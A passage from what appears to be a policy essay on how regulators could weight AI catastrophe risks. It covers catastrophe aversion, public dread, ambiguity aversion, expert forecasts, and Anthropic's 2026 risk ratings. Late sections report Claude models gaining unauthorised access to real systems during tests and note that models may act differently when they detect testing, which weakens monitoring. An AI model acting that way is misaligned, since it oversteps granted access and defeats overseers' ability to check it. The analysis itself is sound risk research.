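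A single cyberattack that kills 10,000 people causes as many deaths as 1,000 cyberattacks that kill ten each, but with a slope of 2, k for the single attack would be 1,000. If the small attacks were spread over several years, hospitals and power companies could repair their systems between attacks, which is a reason to give the large attack a higher H. But if the small attacks all came in the same week, repair crews would be overstretched and the knock-on harm might be nearly as great as from the large one. The number of deaths per attack doesn't reflect this difference. The legal floor of more than 50 deaths in a single incident excludes the small attacks, but none of the arguments for catastrophe aversion justifies ignoring those deaths.

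The argument is strongest when critical systems can fail together. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1% yearly chance of a computer outage that kills ten patients. If the outages are independent, the expected toll is ten deaths a year. If all the hospitals rely on the same AI model, a single flaw could shut them all down at once. If the yearly chance of that is also 1%, the expected toll is still ten deaths a year, provided each outage is as deadly as before. But a hospital can't send its patients to its neighbours if they have failed too. If each outage then kills 30 patients, the expected toll rises to 30 deaths a year.

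A regulator who had studied one hospital and multiplied by 100 would need a k of 3 to correct for leaving out the joint failure. If the regulator had modelled that failure, k would be 1. This error is easy to make with AI because many organisations can run copies of the same model and so share its flaws. Keeney's objection doesn't apply here, since using different models in different hospitals needn't expose any patient to more risk.

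Once severity includes the knock-on harms, k should be close to 1. H can also include any loss from the destruction of a whole community beyond its members' deaths. Until someone has modelled the knock-on effects, a k of 2 or 3 is reasonable if the regulator describes the chain of events behind it. A k of 100 would need knock-on harm 99 times as great as the direct harm. A cyberattack that killed 1,000 people and started a war could do that much harm, but the danger would then come from the choice of target, and a limit based on the number of direct deaths would miss it.

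## Should public dread of a risk count?

Many people find nuclear power more frightening than driving, although driving kills far more people every year. Psychologists use the word "dread" for the features behind such fears, including a lack of control and the potential for many deaths at once. If the public dreads one kind of AI disaster more than another, a regulator might see that as a reason to limit it more strictly, even when the two have the same expected harm.

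### How psychologists measured dread

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues published the founding study, *How safe is safe enough?*, in 1978. They surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. Some participants judged the benefits of each item and others judged the risk of dying from it. Both groups gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got 20. Everyone then decided how many times safer each item would have to be for its risk to be acceptable, and rated it on nine scales, including one for whether people had learned to think about the risk calmly or dreaded it on a gut level.

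Many of the ratings rose and fell together. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that could explain such correlations, and found two. Psychologists have since called them dread risk and unknown risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online with 75 Americans. The table shows how closely each feature followed each factor in the two studies, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

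| Feature of the risk | Unknown risk, original | Unknown risk, repeat | Dread risk, original | Dread risk, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.87 | 0.88 | −0.14 | 0.31 |
| Unknown to the people exposed | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.39 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.28 | −0.10 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | 0.83 | −0.45 | −0.18 |
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
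| Kills many at once | 0.62 | −0.18 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded on a gut level | 0.67 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Certain to be fatal | 0.11 | −0.70 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

Some features stayed in the same category, but lack of control was grouped mainly with unknown risk in 1978 and with dread risk in the repeat. Slovic's widely cited 1987 review also puts lack of control under dread, along with an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Both studies were small, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Still, a regulator who tied a limit to a risk's dread score would get different answers depending on the study used.

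Lay people's sense of risk depends heavily on these features. *Rating the Risks*, from the same research group, compared three groups of lay people with experts. The experts' risk scores closely followed each hazard's annual death toll, and the lay scores did so only moderately. The scores of the League members and a group of students could be predicted almost perfectly from their ratings of dread and lethality and their estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

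Part of the disagreement was about facts. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year. An official study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later deaths from cancer. A regulator who agrees with the public about how severe such an accident would be should raise the severity, H, and leave k unchanged.

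Dread was also a poor guide to how much safety people want. In the repeat study, nuclear power had the highest dread rating, and participants wanted it to be about 2.5 times safer. Commercial aviation was close behind in dread, but on average they would have accepted slightly more risk from it. They wanted skiing, which hardly anyone dreaded, to be 7 to 12 times safer. A few extreme answers could have moved these averages, because each came from only 33 or 42 people. Overall, though, Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant relationship between how high participants rated a risk and how much they wanted it reduced. In 1978, participants had wanted larger reductions in the risks they rated highest.

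### Will people pay more to prevent a dreaded death?

Economists have a more direct way to find k. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay £20 for a measure that lowers their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death, and economists call that amount the value of preventing a fatality. If people would pay twice as much to prevent one kind of death as another, a regulator who accepts their judgement should set k at 2.

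British railways adopted such a premium and later dropped it, as Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013) recount in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*. In 1994 British Rail valued preventing a death at £715,330, the figure used for roads, when the victim had substantial control over the risk. When many people were exposed and had little or no control, it used £2 million, 2.8 times as much. It based the multiplier on the judgement of experienced decision-makers, who considered dread, blame and four other factors.

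In 1994 the economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes ran 30 discussion groups for London Underground, which had begun a safety research programme after a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987. These were the groups that saw little reason to give large accidents priority. Jones-Lee and Loomes also asked them to choose between preventing 25 to 30 deaths in small Underground accidents and preventing the same number on the roads. Of the 218 people who answered, 41% chose the Underground, 15% chose the roads and 44% thought the options equally good. Those with a preference then said how many deaths the other option would have to prevent to be just as good.

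On average, respondents valued preventing an Underground death 1.51 times as much as preventing a road death. The researchers later decided that this was the wrong kind of average. Suppose one person values preventing an Underground death twice as much as a road death, and another half as much. Their preferences should cancel out, but the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which looks like a premium for the Underground. The revised method gives each person's preferred option a score of 1 and the other option a fraction, then compares the totals. In this example both options score 1.5, so there is no premium. With the real answers, the revised method lowered the ratio to 1.16, which Jones-Lee and Spackman treat as effectively equal weight.

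Later studies of the main railways also found little or no premium. In 1998, 130 people in England and Wales valued preventing a rail death 0.83 times as much as preventing a road death. Soon afterwards, a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people and received heavy news coverage. A follow-up with 150 people, including more regular rail users, put the ratio at 1.003. *Public perceptions of risk and preference-based values of safety* (Chilton, Covey and colleagues, 2002) concluded that feelings about different hazards affected people's priorities, but much less than official policies assumed. In 2003 the rail industry adopted the road figure for all accidents.

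To explain why dread didn't produce a premium, Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, tried to separate people's dread of a cause from their reaction to how common it was. They asked 78 people to choose which of two risks should increase. At first they identified the causes only by letters and gave the size of each risk. Then they named the causes and repeated the questions, so that any change in the answers measured dread.

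Participants did dread some causes of death more than others. By the researchers' preferred method, dying in a train accident had a dread effect 3.5 times that of dying as a pedestrian, and dying in a fire in a public place had one 2.8 times as large. These figures are very uncertain, since other ways of averaging the same answers put the train figure anywhere from 0.5 to 19. But participants also cared how large each risk already was. Most wanted to keep the two risks roughly level, so they preferred to add to the smaller one. Because train accidents and public fires are rare, this preference largely cancelled the effect of dread. The researchers therefore advised the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, to use the same value for all the causes of death they had studied.

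The cancellation is a weak argument for equality, because keeping risks level can mean accepting many more deaths. Suppose one cause kills 250 people a year in a population of 50 million and another kills 30. A person who insisted on levelling them would accept up to 230 extra deaths from the rarer cause to avoid 10 from the more common one. A regulator has no good reason to copy that preference, but a regulator who corrects for it must also scrutinize people's dread instead of simply accepting it.

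### The cancer premium

HSE adopted a premium only for cancer. In 2001 it valued preventing a death at about £1 million, and preventing a cancer death at twice that. The doubling reflected the long illness before death and the dread of dying that way. It also matched a British survey from the 1980s, in which people said they would pay almost twice as much to prevent cancer deaths as road deaths.

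Later studies have produced conflicting results. *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions* (McDonald, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) lists findings from several countries. In surveys in Italy and the Czech Republic, people valued preventing a cancer death 1.8 to 2.6 times as highly as preventing a road death. An American study found a ratio of 1.2, and two other studies found no significant difference. Some surveys described the illness in detail, while others left people to imagine it. Some mentioned no delay between exposure and illness, while others specified a delay of decades.

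McDonald and colleagues propose a formula that accounts for the delay:

cancer value / road value = (1 + x) / (1 + r)^d

Here x is the extra weight people give to cancer, r is the yearly rate at which they discount a later death, and d is how many years later the cancer death would come. Another American study found a ratio of 3 when the cancer took 5 years to develop and 1.5 when it took 25. If the illness lasts equally long in both cases, the formula fits these results with a discount rate of about 3.5% a year. The ratio would then be about 3.6 with no delay, and the premium would disappear at a delay of about 37 years. Two studies that use different delays can therefore report very different premiums even if their participants feel the same about cancer.

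The researchers' own survey found that the illness accounted for most of the extra weight, and dread for less. This matters for k because months of pain are part of the harm, so a regulator can add them to H. A 2012 OECD review recommended a similar approach when it found no evidence for a separate cancer premium. Economists still debate the question, but *Estimated values of avoiding cancer risks by cancer site and population* describes using a single value for every kind of death as standard practice among regulatory agencies.

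None of these studies supports a large k. Most ratios lie between 1 and 3, and the higher ones come mainly from cancer, where the illness explains much of the difference. The studies also covered ordinary deaths, which strike people separately or in small groups, so they can't show how people would value preventing the collapse of a society. They do show that people can strongly dread a risk yet place little or no premium on reducing it.

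### Mistake or judgement?

Cass Sunstein thinks public fear often reflects what he calls probability neglect, in which people who picture a terrible outcome give too little thought to how likely it is. In one experiment he cites, people would pay about $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only about $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, a much less vivid threat, people would pay about $1 and $18. Sunstein thinks governments should weigh costs and benefits and try to correct mistaken fears with information.

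Slovic and the legal scholar Dan Kahan argue that this misses what lay people are judging. They say experts who count only deaths leave out things people reasonably care about, such as whether the victims consented and whether the people who profit from a technology also bear its risks. In a 2006 review of one of Sunstein's books, Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues argued that people's emotions about a risk express their values, and that a government which treats those emotions as errors removes those values from democratic debate. Sunstein replied that people's values often shape what they believe about the facts, and that those beliefs can be wrong.

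Both sides have evidence. The shock experiment is hard to explain as a moral judgement, since consent and fairness were the same at both probabilities. But British surveys show that people care about more than the number of deaths. In 2006, nearly 3,000 people compared ways of dying on the railway. They valued preventing the death of an adult trespasser taking a shortcut 0.41 times as much as preventing the death of a passenger behaving responsibly. For a death in a large collision caused by a signal failure, the figure was 1.18. Responsibility made a much bigger difference than the scale or horror of the accident.

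The 2007 report for HSE found something similar. Participants gave preventing rail deaths clear priority over preventing the deaths of car drivers, but the survey had described the drivers as mainly to blame for their accidents. When the researchers used the answers to predict how people would judge drivers who weren't to blame, the weight given to a rail death fell to 1.16 times that given to a driver's death. The priority for rail mostly reflected people's views about who deserved protection, rather than a special dread of train crashes.

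One way to separate a value from a mistake is to agree on the facts first. Suppose two people accept that a biological attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people. If one of them still wants a stricter limit because the victims would have had no say, that is a value and could affect k. If the reason is instead that the attack seems more likely than 1 in 100,000, they disagree about p.

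People who say dread should count may mean that fear is itself a harm, that fear is evidence that the risk estimate left something out, or that a frightened public has the right to demand stricter limits. These claims need different evidence and support different values of k.

### Fear as a harm

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths over the following year with those in earlier years, and estimated that about 1,500 people died because of the switch, roughly six times the number who died aboard the four hijacked planes. The estimate is uncertain because it assumes that fear of flying caused the increase in road deaths, but even half as many deaths would be a serious toll.

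These deaths are part of the harm the attacks caused. The attacks themselves killed nearly 3,000 people, so if Gigerenzer is right, an estimate of severity that ignored the public's reaction would be too low by a third. A regulator who left out those deaths would need a k of 1.5 to correct for them. AI disasters could have similar effects. After a biological attack, people might avoid hospitals even when they needed treatment, and after a cyberattack on banks, they might rush to withdraw their savings. Harms caused by the public's reaction belong in H, like other knock-on harms.

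The same deaths show why fear is a bad guide. Flying was still safer than driving, so people who drove out of fear increased their own risk. A regulator who shared their fear might have added long delays at airports and led even more people to drive.

People also suffer from fear when no disaster happens, and it is less clear that a stricter limit would help them. If Sunstein is right about probability neglect, lowering the tolerated probability of a pandemic from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million won't help someone who lies awake worrying about one. Honest information or visible preparations might help more. Such fear supports a higher k only if the stricter limit would make people less afraid.

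### Fear as evidence

Dread might also prompt a regulator to check whether a risk estimate has left something out. Applying the omission test to the features in the table shows how much that check could add. A count of expected deaths already includes a risk's lethality and the number of people it could kill. Newness and poor scientific knowledge make the estimate less certain, which is a separate reason for caution. Lack of control matters when people can't stop a disaster or recover from it, but a good estimate of severity includes that too.

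That leaves consent and fairness. A count of deaths treats a mountaineer who accepted the danger the same as a bystander who never heard of it, and many people think that is wrong. In the railway survey, people valued the responsible passenger about 2.4 times as much as the trespasser taking a shortcut, so a k of 2 or 3 for risks imposed on people who did nothing to invite them would be roughly in line with public opinion.

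This is a reason to be stricter about AI catastrophes than about mountaineering, but it hardly distinguishes one AI catastrophe from another. People who died in an engineered pandemic would not have chosen the risk, and neither would patients in a hospital shut down by a cyberattack or anyone harmed by an AI system that had escaped control. In each case, the companies and their customers get most of the immediate benefits, while the danger extends to people who never use the technology. If a regulator sets k at 2 for every domain because of this, it still treats the domains equally, and the effect is the same as halving T.

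A company that moved its operations onto an AI system and then lost money in a cyberattack is a partial exception, because it accepted some of the risk in return for a benefit. That might justify a laxer limit on such losses, but it wouldn't justify one on cyberattacks that kill bystanders.

### Fear as a mandate

Even a mistaken public has some right to decide which risks it will live with. If voters understood that a stricter limit on biological risk would deprive them of useful medicines, and still wanted it, a regulator would have a good reason to comply, even if their dread didn't reflect any hidden harm.

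Counting public dread requires knowing what the public wants, and officials are poor at guessing this. British Rail's experts thought that dread, blame and similar factors justified a multiplier of 2.8. When researchers asked the public to make the tradeoff, most of the ratios were close to 1. A regulator who had cited public dread to justify the higher figure would have been claiming public support that didn't exist.

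Dread ratings also don't measure what trade-offs people would accept. Someone who gives biological weapons 7 out of 7 for dread and cyberattacks 3 hasn't agreed to let more people die in cyberattacks so that fewer die of disease. A useful survey would ask how many deaths from cyberattacks a programme would have to prevent to be as good as one that prevented 100 deaths from a biological attack. If the typical answer were 200, that would mean the public wanted a k of 2. The survey would have to be done carefully, because people can misjudge such comparisons. In a 2007 online survey about rail injuries, more than 20% of the people who compared two injuries rated the milder one as worse. Jones-Lee and Spackman recommend interviews or small groups where people can ask questions.

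The public is also divided. Kahan's work suggests that people with different political and cultural outlooks fear different things, so an average level of dread can hide two groups who want opposite policies. A legislature can settle such disagreements openly and revise its decision later. An AI company that chooses its own k and cites public opinion has no comparable authority, particularly if it measured that opinion itself.

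### Which AI disaster would people dread most?

Opinion polls give only a rough picture of how much the public dreads different AI risks. In a YouGov poll in June 2025, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The polls asked different questions of different people, so the gap is only weak evidence that fewer people fear losing control of AI than losing a job to it. Neither poll measured how much people would give up to avoid a biological attack, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

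Judging from the psychometric studies, people probably dread biological attacks more than cyberattacks. A biological attack has nearly every feature the studies link to dread, since an infection can spread out of control and kill people who never accepted the risk. Cyberattacks are more familiar, and their victims usually lose money or time. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals could kill many people, but most people probably don't picture that when they hear the word.

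The public's response to loss of control is harder to predict. It would be uncontrollable by definition and could kill everyone, so it should arouse great dread. But it is also new and poorly understood, and in Fox-Glassman and Weber's study people gave lower risk scores to hazards that ranked higher on unknown risk. This effect and the opposite effect of dread were almost equal in size, so a hazard one step higher on both factors would get about the same score. None of the study's 30 hazards resembled an AI system that resists correction, so the finding may not apply to loss of control. But it fits the common observation that people struggle to fear something they have never seen happen.

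If this guess is right, counting dread would mean stricter limits on the risk from biological weapons than on loss of control. Some experts would reverse that order. Anthropic, for example, thinks that more of the world's future is at stake in automated AI research than in any other threat it discusses. Basing limits on dread would then give the public less protection from risks whose expected harm might be greater.

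That could lead to more deaths. Suppose a government has £100 million to spend, and preventing one expected death costs £4 million for biological attacks and £2.5 million for loss of control. The money could prevent 25 deaths from biological attacks or 40 from loss of control. With a k of 2 for biology, the 25 deaths would count as 50, so the government would choose biology and 15 more people would be expected to die. That would be the right choice if biological deaths really were twice as bad for reasons left out of the estimate, but a mistake if people only found them easier to imagine.

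Low public concern about a risk is no reason to relax its limit, even if a regulator raises k for dreaded risks. People may be unafraid of a danger only because they haven't heard of it or can't picture it. Consistency would suggest a k below 1 for a grave risk that few people fear, but hardly anyone would defend that for a disaster that could kill billions of people.

A lack of public dread may make the danger worse. Voters who don't fear a risk won't press their governments to prepare for it, and companies can neglect it without losing customers. If nobody has paid for monitoring or rehearsed an emergency shutdown, a loss of control becomes more likely and harder to contain. A regulator should include that lack of preparation in its estimates of probability and severity, which would lower the tolerated probability of the underlying failure even with k at 1.

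## Does disagreement about the probability justify more caution?

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe often differ by a factor of ten or more. Some people conclude that a domain where the probability is poorly known needs a stricter limit than one where it is well known, even if both have the same expected harm. Others conclude that regulators should hold back until the evidence improves. Part of the case for caution is arithmetic and applies even to a regulator who doesn't mind uncertainty.

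### Why a best guess is too low

Suppose a regulator thinks the probability of a disaster lies between 0.01% and 10%, and considers each tenfold step equally likely. The probability then has a one-third chance of falling in each of three ranges: 0.01% to 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, and 1% to 10%. The median is about 0.3%, which many people would call their best guess. But the mean is about 1.4%, because the averages within the three ranges are about 0.04%, 0.4% and 3.9%.

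Expected harm depends on the mean. If the disaster would kill 10 million people, the mean gives about 145,000 expected deaths, while the median gives only about 32,000. The highest step accounts for 90% of the expected deaths but barely affects the median.

For a range from a to b spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the median is √(a × b) and the mean is (b − a) / ln(b/a). In this example the mean is 4.6 times the median, so a regulator who compares the median with the limit is 4.6 times too lax. Setting k to 4.6 would correct the mistake, but using the mean and leaving k at 1 is simpler.

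The mistake is larger in domains with a wider range. A range from 0.1% to 1% has the same median of 0.3%, but its mean is only 0.39%. A regulator who compared medians would treat the two domains alike, although the one with the wider range has 3.7 times the expected harm. Uncertainty about severity can have a similar effect, and a much larger one if severity has no upper bound.

Surveys show the same gap between median and mean. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was about 19%.

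Averaging survey answers is riskier than averaging one careful person's range, because a few hasty answers of 90% can raise the mean a lot. Other researchers in the survey estimated the chance of the same outcome from any advance in AI, not just from a failure of control. Their median was lower, at 5%, even though the broader event must be at least as likely as the narrower one. A regulator should therefore decide how much weight each estimate deserves before averaging them.

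### Ellsberg's urns

Some people would want a stricter limit on the less certain risk even after a regulator had used the mean. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns that each contain 100 balls. One has 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other has only red and black balls, but nobody knows how many of each. A person names a colour, draws a ball, and wins $100 if the ball is that colour.

Most people would rather draw from the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single estimate of the chance of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because someone who thinks red is less than 50% likely there should prefer the second urn when betting on black. Economists call uncertainty about the probability itself ambiguity, and the preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

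In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) proposed a rule that fits these choices. A person works out each option's expected result under every probability that seems plausible, then picks the option whose worst expected result is best. If the second urn could contain anywhere from 40 to 60 red balls, the worst expected result of a bet on either colour is $40, compared with $50 for the first urn.

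*A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) proposed a less extreme rule. A person gives each plausible probability a weight, works out the expected result under each, and averages those results after adjusting them with a curve that makes bad results count for more. If the curve is a straight line, the rule gives the ordinary weighted average. The more sharply it bends, the closer the rule comes to counting only the worst expected result.

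To apply these rules to AI, suppose one disaster has a known probability of 1%. A second disaster's probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, so its mean is also 1%. The table shows, for each rule, the known probability that would be as bad as the second disaster's uncertain one. Dividing that known probability by the mean gives k.

| Rule for the uncertain disaster | Equally bad known probability | k |
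|---|---|---|
| Use the mean | 1% | 1 |
| Square the expected harm under each probability, average, and take the square root | 1.35% | 1.35 |
| Put three-quarters of the weight on the worse probability | 1.45% | 1.45 |
| Use the worst case | 1.9% | 1.9 |

A k of 1.9 means accepting up to 190 expected deaths from the well-understood disaster to avoid 100 from the uncertain one. Someone who finds that trade unattractive should choose a k closer to 1.

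The worst-case rule gives a larger k when the range is wider. For a range of 0.01% to 10%, the worst case is about seven times the mean, so k is about 7. If the upper end were 1%, k would be about 5, and the tolerated mean would change too. The result depends heavily on which estimates the regulator considers plausible, so a single forecaster with an extreme view could determine the limit. The smooth rule is less vulnerable to this, because an estimate with little weight has little influence unless the curve bends very sharply.

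### Refusing free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, object that these rules lead to strange behaviour once people can learn something. For example, an urn might hold 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person can bet that a ball drawn from it will be black or yellow, or that it will be red or yellow. The worst-case rule picks the first bet, which has a known two-thirds chance of winning, because the second bet's chance could be as low as one-third if there are no yellow balls.

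Now suppose someone offers to tell the person whether the ball is yellow before they choose. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the person has to choose between red and black, and the worst-case rule picks red because there may be no black balls. A person who accepts the offer therefore ends up with the bet on red or yellow, which they would have rejected without the information. By their own standards, they would do better to refuse the offer. An AI regulator who followed the rule could similarly turn down a free safety test.

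Defenders of ambiguity aversion have several replies. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Siniscalchi, 2009) argues that people who can predict their own later choices may sensibly avoid information that would lead them off their plan. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) avoids the problem by restricting which sets of probabilities a person can hold, though this can rule out some of the choices the theory was meant to explain. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) makes a more basic argument that if the evidence doesn't favour any single probability, choosing one anyway may be less rational than admitting that it doesn't.

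The last reply is the most relevant to AI, where a figure such as 1% may rest on very little evidence. But while it supports the view that people can reasonably be averse to ambiguity, it doesn't show that a regulator has to be. Other people lose their lives if the regulator's aversion diverts money from a known risk to a less certain one with the same mean probability.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that people in Ellsberg's experiment are applying a habit that serves them well elsewhere. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet often knows more about the odds than the person who takes it. A regulator is in the same position as the person taking the bet when a company asks to release a model. The company may have run twenty tests and submitted the best five. The regulator then has good reason to be suspicious, but should respond by raising its estimate of the probability or asking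 for the other fifteen results, neither of which requires a higher k.

A government that manages many risks also has less reason to plan for the worst case in each. Suppose it faces 20 independent risks, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The chance that all 20 have the higher probability is about one in a million, and the overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel. This argument is weaker for AI catastrophes because there are only a few domains and their risks are related. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasters may have underestimated the risk in every domain at once.

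### Is loss of control more uncertain?

Adjusting for ambiguity would treat the domains differently only if some were more ambiguous than others. The forecasts provide little evidence that loss of control is more ambiguous than the other domains, even though its lack of precedent suggests it would be.

The best comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran in 2022 and published in 2023. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions) exchanged arguments for months and then estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of people within five years. The table compares the superforecasters' medians with those of the specialists in each risk. The last column gives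 k under the worst-case rule if a regulator considers both medians equally credible.

| Disaster by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio | Worst-case k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 1.8 |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 | 2.0 |

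The two estimates differed by more percentage points for AI than for pathogens, but k depends on their ratio. That ratio was somewhat larger for AI in the catastrophe questions and far larger for pathogens in the extinction questions, yet each k for AI is within about 10% of the matching k for pathogens. With only two equally credible estimates, k can't exceed 2. Using the full range of individual answers would give higher values. The AI questions covered more than loss of control, and the tournament had no matching question about cyberattacks.

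These forecasts are now old, and AI has since advanced faster than either group expected. In 2025, the institute checked the tournament's short-term predictions. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects, and people's short-term accuracy was only weakly related to how likely they thought extinction was. So a regulator can't use these results to decide which group to believe about extinction.

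More recent surveys measure disagreement less well. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. They estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies took no further measures. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to institutions. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%).

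Those intervals show how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, and individual answers varied much more. If similar numbers of experts answered both questions, the wider interval for weapons and cyberattacks suggests that experts disagreed about them at least as much as about dangerous capabilities. The survey's categories also don't match the three domains. Weapons and cyberattacks share one category, and dangerous capabilities include both abilities that people could misuse and abilities that an uncontrolled system could use by itself.

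The survey's method also reduced disagreement, because experts answered in three rounds and could revise their estimates after seeing other people's reasons. Revision can remove misunderstandings, but people can also converge because they share a blind spot. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies.

Some people at AI companies think extinction is much more likely than the superforecasters did. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (September 2026) reported one such estimate, made after a colleague resigned over similar concerns. One researcher's estimate doesn't show how common such views are, but a regulator using the worst-case rule would have to decide whether to include it.

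Researchers can also reduce uncertainty more easily in some domains than in others. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people is. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Researchers can test for that ability, and the result would settle part of the disagreement. Tests for loss of control are less informative because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. This difference is a stronger reason than the forecasts to consider loss of control more ambiguous, though it doesn't indicate how much higher k should be.

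### Anthropic's 2026 ratings

Anthropic changed its risk ratings in 2026 and cited uncertainty as a reason. Every few months, the company publishes a risk report that rates each main threat in words. The table shows the ratings from the first two reports. The second report uses the term misalignment in high-stakes settings for what the first called sabotage by AI models.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
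|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April between the two reports, rated the misalignment risk from a new model as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating rose to "low" in August, after incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, and the UK AI Security Institute had reported another incident from its own testing.

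The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, but raised the rating because of the uncertainty. Senior people at the company had argued for and against the change.

This looks like ambiguity aversion, but the incidents could also have raised the estimate itself. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong summary of the August report, points out that many of Anthropic's arguments treat a lack of observed misbehaviour as evidence that misbehaviour is rare. The strength of those arguments depends on how well the company can detect misbehaviour. Thezvi objects that Anthropic did not notice its three incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to review past tests.

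Suppose Anthropic had started with a 10% probability that a model had some dangerous tendency, and had then seen no sign of it. The probability falls to about 1.1% if its monitoring would catch such a tendency 90% of the time, but only to about 5.3% if monitoring would catch it half the time. Losing confidence in the monitoring can therefore raise the estimate almost fivefold, even if the model has done nothing new. The equal rule, with k at 1, would take this into account.

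Thezvi also notices that Anthropic had already rated one part of the misalignment risk, the risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model, as "low". The total can't be lower than one of its parts, so if the words mean the same thing throughout, the overall rating couldn't have been "very low". Thezvi would choose "medium", but nobody can settle the dispute because the ratings have no strict definitions. If Anthropic published a range of probabilities for each rating, outsiders could see how much of the change came from the estimate and how much was a margin for uncertainty.

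At least one of the February ratings also turned out to be too confident. Anthropic later found that its filters against biological weapons hadn't been running on the platforms where contractors rate its models. It found no clear misuse, but The Next Web reports that Anthropic now considers the February risk from known weapons to have been low instead of very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its February rating of "very low" for automated research.

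In August Anthropic was less confident about that threat too. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models. All four threats now had the same rating, although Anthropic still considered the threat from new weapons especially uncertain. In February it had said that the new-weapons threat was inherently hard to connect to tests of what models can do.

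A company can raise its estimate of a risk without setting a stricter limit on it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic wasn't slowing development broadly. The company had no plans to release its strongest internal model, but it described that model as one of many exploratory versions never intended for release. Anthropic became less sure that its risk was very low, but still judged that the benefits of its work outweighed the risks. If its limit stayed the same while its risk estimate rose closer to that limit, that would be consistent with k = 1.

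### Weak evidence as a reason for leniency

Other people argue that weak evidence is a reason against strict limits, because a regulator shouldn't impose heavy costs to prevent a risk that nobody can show is real. OpenAI has no formal limits for some autonomous abilities, which has a similar effect.

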